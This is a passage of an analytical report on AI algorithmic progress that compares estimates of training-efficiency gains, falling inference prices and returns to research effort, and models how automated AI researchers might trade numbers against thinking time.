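A post in Epoch AI's newsletter, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 regression, estimates that training efficiency grows about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x. The post also says this number looks suspicious because it implies a roughly million-fold efficiency gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart and whose designs are not very different.

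The post's main explanation is better data, following an argument by Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily, add synthetic text, and choose the mixture to suit the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data. This would explain why capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. But some of the studies that found very fast progress tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or distilled from larger ones, so the post doesn't claim that data accounts for everything.

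Distillation also shows why catch-up progress can be a poor guide to progress at the frontier. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30-fold, but it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation doesn't produce capabilities beyond the teacher's. In an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, such a gain would mostly let developers run more copies of the best existing model.

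### Retraining with old components

None of these estimates shows which inventions were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find them with ablation experiments, which involve removing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. They started with a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced individual parts, such as the optimiser (which adjusts the parameters during training), with older versions.

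Most of the innovations tested improved training efficiency by less than 2x each, and their gains overlapped. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer arrived in 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Including published estimates for untested innovations still left the total below 100x, whereas the 2024 regression had implied about 22,000x over roughly a decade.

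Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ for the modern Transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM, where $C$ is training compute. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale:

$$\text{efficiency gain} \propto C^{\frac{0.093}{0.067}-1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

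Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements barely changed the exponent.

Extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the gains look very different:

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Size at 2023 scale | Depends on scale? |
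|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352x | Yes |
| Better balance of parameters and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7x | Yes |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6x | No |
| Total | about 3,360x | 88 per cent of the doublings |

The total works out to about 2.1x a year. These figures are revised from a conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gives a total of 6,930x, of which Tadepalli attributes 2,700x to scale-dependent changes. The remainder is 2.6x in both versions.

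The headline number halved between versions, which suggests it is not firm. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. If the gap between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x respectively, even with the curve pinned to a measured point. Better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap, and there were no experiments on data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within 3x of one another in training efficiency, though the researchers who ran it claim 10x for their own new dataset. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large it is at the frontier or how much data contributed.

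### What remains when the chips are fixed

On a fixed stock of chips, developers could not rely on ever-larger training runs, but more than the scale-independent gain of 2.6x (about 9 per cent a year) would still have been available to them. A developer with a large, fixed budget gets the full benefit that a new method offers at that budget, even if the method would do little for a smaller developer.

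At a fixed budget of $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20x, or 1.3x a year over 11 years. At a fixed budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the same inventions would have given the full 3,360x, an average of 2.1x a year, but most of that gain would have come in a single jump in 2017. A developer who already had the Transformer and the 2023 budget would have gained at most 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10x, over the six years after 2017, which is less than 1.5x a year. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a similar figure of perhaps 10x since 2018 for improvements to the core learning algorithm, but it relies heavily on the same experiments.

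If the supply of chips were fixed, the return on old inventions would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this growing return with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. The growth relative to LSTMs requires no new inventions, and it would stop as soon as training compute stopped growing. A developer with a fixed supply of chips could put a larger share of them into one training run, but could not keep increasing that share for long.

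Training efficiency on fixed chips would therefore depend on how often researchers find something as important as the Transformer, and on how many smaller gains remain. Automated researchers might find both faster, but they could miss methods that help only at large scale, because these can look unremarkable in small tests. Better data could avoid this problem if its benefits don't also depend on scale. The post in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that better training environments alone could perhaps sustain an explosion, but the researcher who wrote it now considers one less likely, because so much progress may depend on growing training compute.

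### From yearly rates to returns

The yearly growth rate of training efficiency does not show whether progress would accelerate, because research effort was growing too. The training returns, $r_T$, are the logarithmic growth rate of training efficiency divided by that of research effort, so measuring research effort matters as much as measuring efficiency. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If the number of researchers doubles every year, $r_T$ is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6. If the number of researchers triples, $r_T$ is 1, and if it grows by 50%, $r_T$ is about 2.7.

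Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) uses the number of different authors who publish in a field. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) made a similar estimate for computer chess. Tadepalli lists their results:

| Estimate | Field | Returns to research effort | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
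| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. The chess estimate is at best an analogy, since software for one game may run out of improvements sooner than AI research as a whole. Counting authors can also mislead because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a narrow definition of the field omits contributors from neighbouring fields, while a broad one includes people who did not contribute. Either error changes the result if the number of people wrongly omitted or included grew at a different rate from the rest. The number of staff at the leading companies may also have grown at a different rate from the number of published authors.

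The individual estimates of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which is the reverse of a parallel-work penalty. With these values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same extends this to about 23 months. With Forethought's λ of 0.3, it takes about six years. All three versions have the same returns of about 1.4, so historical data could correctly show whether the loop accelerates without showing much about how quickly it does.

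Most estimates of the returns also leave out gains from post-training and from better tools around the model, and including these would raise the estimates. According to the post in Epoch AI's newsletter, replacing the usual growth figure of 3x a year with 10x would raise them "several-fold". But the ratio uses logarithms, and the logarithm of 10 is only 2.1 times that of 3, so the estimates would roughly double. They would rise by less if progress sped up because companies hired more researchers.

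Growth in compute, by contrast, inflates the historical estimates, which attribute every gain in training efficiency to researchers, including gains that appeared only because training runs grew. If larger runs produced half of the measured doublings in language models, the central estimate would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expect the true value on fixed chips to be lower than the historical data suggest. Gundlach and colleagues' results make such a halving plausible, but their extrapolation is too uncertain to determine the size of the correction.

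### Training returns and the size of the workforce

The number of automated researchers depends on runtime efficiency, so $r_T$ is the wrong quantity for counting them, even if measured perfectly. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of returns to AI research nevertheless use training efficiency, and that nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency.

Chan and colleagues show that if every software gain reduces the compute needed to run AI systems, the number of researchers rises in proportion to software, and the single-measure model applies directly. If every gain instead improves training efficiency, the model applies only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to that efficiency. They call this assumption, which sets θ to 1 in the notation used earlier, "potentially questionable".

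With the published values, that choice determines whether progress accelerates. If there are no separate runtime gains and better models cost the same to run, progress accelerates when θ is above 1/$r_T$, which is 0.53 for the language estimate and 0.79 for the vision estimate. A θ of 1 is enough in both cases. But suppose better models are worth nothing extra, and developers use training gains only to run more copies of equally capable ones. When a gain saves data and parameters equally, only half of its doublings lower running cost. The returns in numbers of researchers are then 0.95 for language and 0.63 for vision, both below the threshold of 1. If most of the gain saved data, as Ho and colleagues' decomposition suggests, the returns are lower still, and acceleration would depend on gains in runtime efficiency that none of these studies measured.

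## Price data: how fast running costs have fallen

Developers publish prices but rarely say how much compute their models need to run, so researchers estimate gains in runtime efficiency mostly from the price of a given level of performance. In the best-known series, that price falls about 50-fold a year, far faster than any central estimate of growth in training efficiency. Much of the fall has causes other than better software. After researchers adjust for the ones they can measure, there is little evidence that runtime efficiency has grown faster than training efficiency.

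### Building a price series

To build a price series, a researcher picks a benchmark score, looks up the price of the cheapest model that had reached it at each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The slope of the line gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. A model entered a series if it reached the fixed score at a lower price than every earlier model that had done so. One series used GPT-4's score of 33 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

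| Date | Cheapest model so far to match GPT-4 | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold. Almost all of the fall came in the first 14 months.

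Across all benchmarks and scores, Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell by between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The 900x rate, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, comes from a line fitted to only four models, all released within seven months of 2024. The 9x rate is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test, over 18 months. Even for a single model, the rate depends on the test. Matching GPT-4 became about 16x cheaper a year on MMLU, 40x on GPQA Diamond, and 75x on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots.

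When Cottier and colleagues dropped data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50x to 200x. They took this as a sign that prices had recently started falling faster, but were unsure whether the fastest rates would last. The data ended in February 2025, so the higher figure covers little more than a year.

### What a price contains

The price of getting a model to do a task is the product of four numbers:

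$$\text{price per task} = \text{tokens per task} \times \text{compute per token} \times \text{cost of compute} \times \text{markup}$$

Runtime efficiency concerns only the first two, which together give the compute needed for the task. If the price falls because of the other two, a fixed stock of chips cannot run more automated researchers than before.

The markup falls when providers compete harder, or when they sell below cost to win customers. The investment firm a16z argued in 2024 that open models had reduced profit margins because rival companies could host the same model. Cottier and colleagues thought shrinking margins might explain some of the price falls but found no clear evidence of this. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI attributed the falls to both stronger competition and large efficiency gains.

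The cost of compute falls as chips improve, but also as providers use more of each chip's capacity. To generate a token, a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each load to serve many requests at once, which is called batching. A provider that gains customers can run larger batches, so each token costs less even if the software stays the same. A developer whose chips already run full batches could not repeat that gain. Better software for combining requests is a real gain in runtime efficiency, but it also lowers prices, so we cannot tell from price data alone whether prices fell because of better software or more customers.

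The number of tokens used per task can rise or fall. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps, so they can cost more per task even when they cost less per token. Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models for this reason. They also checked six of their trends against the full cost of running the test. The largest gap was for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the full cost fell 200x a year and the price per token fell 400x.

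Newer reasoning models can also match earlier models' scores with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a comparison by Epoch AI on a set of hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million. Compute probably fell by less than the ninefold drop in tokens, since GPT-5.2 is likely to be larger and to need more compute per token.

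The measured fall in prices also depends on the mix of tokens. Cottier and colleagues averaged the prices of input and output tokens at a ratio of three to one, but automated researchers would probably use a very different mix. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that when agents fixed software at a low reasoning setting, 90 per cent of their tokens were cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse at a discount. Output made up less than 4 per cent of the tokens but 54 per cent of the spending. The three-to-one average leaves out cached tokens, so it would miss any change in their price.

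Finally, benchmark scores may overstate a model's ability, because developers sometimes train on benchmark questions by accident or design their training around a benchmark. A small, cheap model can then match an older model's score without matching its ability at other work. The measured price of performance would fall without making research any cheaper to automate.

### Removing margins and hardware

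Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the fall that comes from software. (Hans Gundlach also led the retraining experiments described in the previous section.) They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of running the whole test, so it already allows for models that write at greater length. They then fitted

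$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

where $t$ is time in years and the logit, $\log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$, stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a fixed score. The main analysis kept only frontier models, dropping any model if an earlier one had been both cheaper and better.

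On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.4x to 11.5x. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, it fell 11.7x a year. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, the estimate was 4.7x a year, but the interval ran from 0.7x to 32x, so the cost may not have fallen. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to AI research, but it had the least data, with 13 frontier observations against 53 for GPQA Diamond.

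Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models to limit the effect of margins. Anyone can download and host these models, so a host that charges much more than its costs should lose customers to a rival. For these models, the cost of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6x a year. They then removed hardware progress, which they put at a 30 per cent yearly fall in the cost of a fixed amount of computing. This leaves a fall of 3.22x a year attributed to software (4.6 × 0.7), with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

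The full decomposition for GPQA Diamond is therefore

$$\underbrace{5.3}_{\text{total}} \approx \underbrace{1.15}_{\text{margins}} \times \underbrace{1.43}_{\text{hardware}} \times \underbrace{3.22}_{\text{software}}$$

The same steps for AIME give 2.5 for margins, 1.43 for hardware and 3.28 for software. The two software figures are almost identical, even though the totals differ by a factor of two. This is somewhat reassuring, but the margins term includes anything that separates open models from the whole market. Companies that keep their models closed may also have had better methods for reducing running costs. If so, part of the margins term is runtime efficiency, and 3.22x is too low for the companies most likely to automate AI research.

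Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in the hardware step. They took the 30 per cent from an Epoch AI analysis, which found that performance per dollar rose by 30 per cent a year. Dividing by 1.3, rather than multiplying by 0.7 as they did, gives 3.5x.

The choice of models matters far more. When all open-weight models are included, not just the frontier ones, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year. After the hardware adjustment the figure is 0.85x, which would mean that models needed slightly more compute each year to reach the same score, though the interval of 0.43x to 1.70x includes modest progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the other models are built for other goals, such as speed, and that a buyer who wants performance at the lowest price will choose from the frontier. A developer running automated researchers would presumably do the same.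 But selecting the models with the best scores for their price also favours those that scored well by chance or were tuned to the test.

The rate of decline also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a score in the highest range fell 31x a year, compared with 1.7x in the lowest range. Applying one rate to automated researchers is therefore risky, because they would need to perform at or beyond the top of today's range.

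Gundlach and colleagues check their result against an experimental study of energy use, in which software gave a 3.1x gain with hardware held constant, and describe the two as similar. But the 3.1x gain covers two years, 2023 to 2025, so it works out to about 1.8x a year, which is inside their interval but well below 3.22x.

### Slower falls since 2025

Tracking the price of the cheapest model measures the lower edge of the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to scores on 64 benchmarks. A regression estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model and how much the price of a given level of capability changes from month to month.

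From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 2.4). Prices of models already on sale fell by only 7 per cent a year. The rest of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The quality-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

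Zhu also looked for signs that models had trained on the benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks suitable for the test behaved differently for newer and older models, which is what such training would produce. Without those six, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly fall shrank from 1.7x to 1.4x, a difference too uncertain to establish. The difference is clear in a version of the index that treats the capability estimates as exact, where the fall shrank from 2.4x to 1.5x.

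Part of the gap between 1.7x and 50x comes from differences in method. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 2.4x a year, over nearly the same period as Cottier and colleagues' data. An average over the whole market falls more slowly than the lowest prices in it, especially if it gives obscure models the same weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found a fall of about 7x a year when all models were weighted equally and 22x when they were weighted by use.

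The period probably matters as well. Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Cottier and colleagues did. The price fell 1.6x a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3x for those in the top quarter. The acceleration that Cottier and colleagues saw in 2024 therefore does not seem to have continued, at least in prices per token. Du (2026) reports similarly modest rates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (1.9x a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (1.6x a year). The models in each tier improved over time, so these figures understate the fall at a fixed level of performance.

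#### The price of a completed task

For counting automated researchers, the price of a completed task is more useful than the price of a token. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for quality as before. The result changes sign with the window:

| Period, ending July 2026 | Quality-adjusted price per task, yearly change |
|---|---|
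| From April 2025 | Rises 36 per cent |
| From September 2025 | Rises 120 per cent |
| From March 2026 | Falls 38 per cent |

All three intervals include both a rise and a fall. The rows also come from slightly different versions of the regression, so they differ in more than their starting date. An earlier version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu has since withdrawn because the data do not establish it.

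The main problem is that Zhu had to apply token counts from a single set of measurements, taken in the summer of 2026, to every earlier month. Most observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. The index can't show whether a model came to use fewer tokens after its release.

Emberson and Roodman (Epoch AI, 2026) also look at the price of completed tasks, and estimate that it falls 13-fold a year. They used the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's per-task data show no clear trend, but they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier, so this is not evidence against the 13x estimate. If hardware improved by 1.3x to 1.43x a year, software would account for at most 9x to 10x, before allowing for margins.

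### Running costs beside training gains

The table compares these results with the training estimates from the previous section. For running costs, the yearly gain is the factor by which the cost falls each year. The training estimates are measured in compute, not money, so they need no correction for margins or chip prices.

| Channel | Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly gain | Range | Corrected for |
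|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Epoch AI, median of its 2025 series | Benchmark score | 50x | 9x to 900x | Neither tokens, margins nor hardware |
| Running | Emberson and Roodman | Level of performance | 13x | not given | Tokens per task |
| Running | Gundlach and colleagues, all frontier models | GPQA Diamond score | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | Tokens per task |
| Running | Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight | GPQA Diamond score | 4.6x | 2.2x to 9.6x | Tokens, most margins |
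| Running | Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight | GPQA Diamond score | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x | Tokens, most margins, hardware |
| Running | Zhu, price per token | Estimated capability | 1.7x | 1.1x to 2.4x | Neither tokens, margins nor hardware |
| Training | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x | Already in compute |
| Training | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6x | 2x to 50x | Already in compute |
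| Training | Scher | Capability level | 20x | 2x to 200x | Already in compute |

On this evidence, the runtime channel has not clearly moved faster than the training channel. The corrected 3.2x is slightly above Ho and colleagues' 2.7x, but the intervals overlap almost completely. It is below both training estimates that use benchmark scores, which are the fairer comparison because the running-cost series use benchmark scores too. However, the periods differ, and distillation may inflate the estimates of catch-up progress.

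Tadepalli uses the 3.22x figure as a measure of efficiency progress, and notes that published estimates of that progress differ by an order of magnitude. Using the raw 50x figure for runtime efficiency in a takeoff model would give a very different result from using 3.22x.

#### Gains that count twice

The corrected figure of 3.2x a year is still not the $E$ of the two-stock model, which should include only savings that training efficiency does not already account for. Gundlach and colleagues define software progress broadly enough to cover better training data and distillation. Suppose training efficiency grows 2.7x a year. If those gains save data and parameters equally, they cut running costs by the square root of 2.7, or 1.6x, without any separate work on running models, which leaves 2.0x a year for $E$. $E$ would be 1.2x if the training gains saved only parameters, and 3.2x if they saved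 only data.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) offers some support for the last case. It notes that parameter efficiency, as Ho and colleagues measured it, grew about ten times more slowly than the runtime gains implied by Cottier and colleagues' prices, so most of the fall in running costs would have come from other sources. But that measurement is fragile, and *Meek Models* calls the extent of algorithmic progress in running models an open question.

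Some of the fall may not be an efficiency gain. a16z attributes much of the improvement in small models to over-training, which moves compute from running to training. If over two years the industry had gone from compute-optimal models to ones trained with ten times the compute, the 4.7-fold saving calculated earlier would account for 2.2x a year. Measured in doublings, that is about two-thirds of the observed 3.2x a year. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the extra training compute from other uses, and could make this shift only once.

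#### How fast the workforce would grow

These differences greatly affect how quickly the number of automated researchers could grow. Chan and colleagues write that, after full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". At a steady 3.2x a year on fixed chips, that expansion would take about four years (two and a half to eleven across the 90 per cent interval). At 13x a year it would take less than two years, but some of that growth would need better chips. Only a rate like the 200x that Cottier and colleagues found for 2024 would shorten the expansion to months, unless the automated researchers sped up the gains.

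AI companies could narrow this range by reporting how much compute their models use on a fixed set of research tasks, and how that changes between versions. The self-reported figures from 2026 that Chan and colleagues cite measure how much of the work AI does. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May and completed 26 per cent of its research and development work under only high-level supervision by August. These figures could rise even if each automated researcher cost as much to run as before. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report algorithmic efficiency improvements alongside the extent of automation.

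## Experiments with longer reasoning: spending running compute on quality

Price series track the cost of a fixed level of performance. When runtime efficiency improves, a developer can also keep the cost fixed and let each copy of a model spend longer on its work, which produces better AI researchers instead of more of them. Whether this is a good use of the chips depends on how quickly the returns to extra thinking fall, which researchers have now measured on tasks that resemble AI research.

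### Ways to spend more on one problem

The simplest way to use running compute to improve quality is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer, so that it can detect a mistake or try another approach. A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer, but this requires a checker, such as a program that tests code. With search, the system checks its work along the way by drafting several partial solutions, dropping the weak ones and extending the rest. Several copies of the model can also work as a team of agents, for example with one planning experiments and another writing the code.

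Two results from 2024 drew attention to these methods. Bradley Brown and colleagues studied repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*, and OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), roughly 100 times as much running compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from around 20 to around 80 per cent. The 100 is an estimate because the chart in OpenAI's announcement had no numbers on its compute axis. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that, also in 2024, Snell and colleagues found that a smaller model with well-allocated thinking time can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems.

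### Where the returns flatten

The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested much larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 up to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table covers the four benchmarks closest to research work. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens is calculated from the budgets and the measured gains.

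| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in score (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | One long run | Ten short runs, same total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1m to 10m | 11.7 | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3m to 10m | 1.3 | about 9 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5m | 11.9 | about 6 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
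| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16m to 30m | 0.3 | about 1 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

On SWE-Bench Pro the curve is nearly flat by 16 million tokens. On TerminalBench all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, though the curve looks just as flat because the budget grew so little. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

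As in Roberts and colleagues' tests, the last column counts a problem as solved if any run succeeds, which makes repeated sampling look better than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions within a single run added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and only 9 when it did not. Splitting the budget across several runs also helps newer models less, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

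#### Research tasks

Agents that do AI research show a similar pattern of large early gains. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve a model after its main training phase. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's tokens, and the remaining 11 million or so added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not replace it even when it was wrong.

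METR (2026) found something similar in the NanoGPT experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite. METR compares the returns to spending on agents and on people, and calls the budget at which the two curves cross the expenditure horizon. It estimates horizons of between $0 and $3,000 for the six agent runs. At METR's estimate of human costs, $3,000 of human work yields an improvement of about 1.2 per cent. Running an agent twice may not double the gain, because an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement will largely find the same ones again. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so these curves show the returns to a research budget more than the returns to reasoning.

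Newer models have done better on less thoroughly optimised problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight unpublished AI research tasks, each with 40 hours on one H100 chip. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. Time spent thinking did not count towards the 40 hours. The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model reaches a given score with half the experimental compute that the best human expert needed.

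With Claude Opus 5, the multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then had the model keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or received the result. The model began to write down numerical predictions and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. On six of the tasks, this change raised the multiplier by a further factor of 1.38, for 53 per cent more total cost, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. The quality of the final result, relative to the best expert, rose less than the multiplier, from 0.92 at low effort to 1.11 at the maximum, so the extra thinking mainly reduced the number of experiments needed.

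Systems for search and teamwork are harder to judge because they usually use more compute. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a system can look better just because it used more compute than the one it is compared with. *PrimeScientist* (2026) avoids this problem by holding the token budget fixed. Its system uses a substantial share of its tokens to choose between research directions. It made 112 research attempts across six tasks, compared with 158 for a simpler system, and its results were comparable or better. In TasteVal, dividing the work between agents did not help. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when one copy planned and another wrote the code, and 0.80 when a single agent did both at about half the cost. That difference is well within the error, and Jaffe and Sherburn split the roles to isolate research judgement, not to improve results.

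### Fewer researchers who think for longer

Suppose a stock of chips can run $N$ researchers at some baseline amount of thinking. If each piece of work takes $k$ times as much thinking, the chips finish a $k$th as many, which is equivalent to dividing the number of researchers by $k$. In return, each researcher's productivity rises by a factor $Q(k)$. With the parallel-work penalty λ from the earlier models,

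$$\text{pace of research} \propto \left(\frac{N}{k}\right)^{\lambda} Q(k)$$

The penalty applies only to numbers, so $Q(k)$ stands outside the bracket. The pace is highest where 1 per cent more thinking raises productivity by λ per cent:

$$\frac{d\ln Q}{d\ln k} = \lambda$$

This numerical example uses 10,000 researchers, a λ of 0.5 and the invented curve $Q(k) = 5k/(k+4)$, under which longer thinking can make a researcher at most five times as productive. The last two columns show how much the pace rises if runtime efficiency improves by 10 per cent and the developer puts the whole gain to a single use.

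| Thinking, $k$ | Researchers | Productivity of each | Pace of research | 10% gain spent on copies | 10% gain spent on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +4.9% | +7.8% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1.67 | 1.18 | +4.9% | +6.5% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2.50 | 1.25 | +4.9% | +4.8% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 3.33 | 1.18 | +4.9% | +3.1% |
| 16 | 625 | 4.00 | 1.00 | +4.9% | +1.9% |

The best choice is 2,500 researchers who each think four times as long. At that point, a small runtime gain speeds up research by the same amount whether the developer spends it on more researchers or longer thinking. If it didn't, the developer could speed up research by moving compute from the less useful option to the more useful one. So a takeoff model needs to count a small runtime gain only once, in $r_E$, with no separate bonus for better answers, even if the developer spends the gain entirely on quality.

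Without a parallel-work penalty, the best $k$ would be the one with the lowest cost per unit of work. Ord calls this point the sweet spot in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). With a penalty, the best $k$ is above the sweet spot. The invented curve has no sweet spot because its returns diminish from the start, whereas real agents achieve very little below some minimum amount of thinking.

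As a rough estimate for current models, TasteVal's 1.38x gain for 1.53x the cost means that 1 per cent more spending raised the multiplier by about 0.76 per cent. That is above Forethought's λ of 0.6, which suggests that a developer should run fewer copies of Claude Opus 5 and let each think for longer than the maximum setting allows. But the interval is wide enough to include no benefit. The total cost also includes chips and coding, so spending on thinking must have risen by more than 53 per cent. The multiplier measures the experiments saved, not a researcher's whole output.

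#### How training changes the best choice

The best $k$ in the formula does not depend on $N$. After a tenfold runtime gain, the developer in the example should still choose a $k$ of 4 and run 25,000 researchers, which makes research 3.2 times as fast. Using the whole gain for longer thinking would make it only 1.8 times as fast. The developer should put most of a large runtime gain into quality only if something else changes, for instance if extra copies become less and less useful as the workforce grows.

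Better training can also change how long each researcher should think, by teaching a model to make good use of a longer chain of thought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that many improvements made after the main training phase do this. Suppose such an improvement changes the curve to $Q(k) = 9k/(k+8)$. A researcher who thinks briefly is no better than before, but the ceiling on quality rises from 5 to 9. The best $k$ is now 8, so the developer runs 1,250 researchers instead of 2,500, and each is 1.8 times as productive. Research goes 27 per cent faster with half the workforce. A model that ties training gains to quality and runtime gains to the number of researchers would miss the fall in the workforce, although its estimate of the overall pace could still be right.

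#### Tasks that no amount of thinking makes possible

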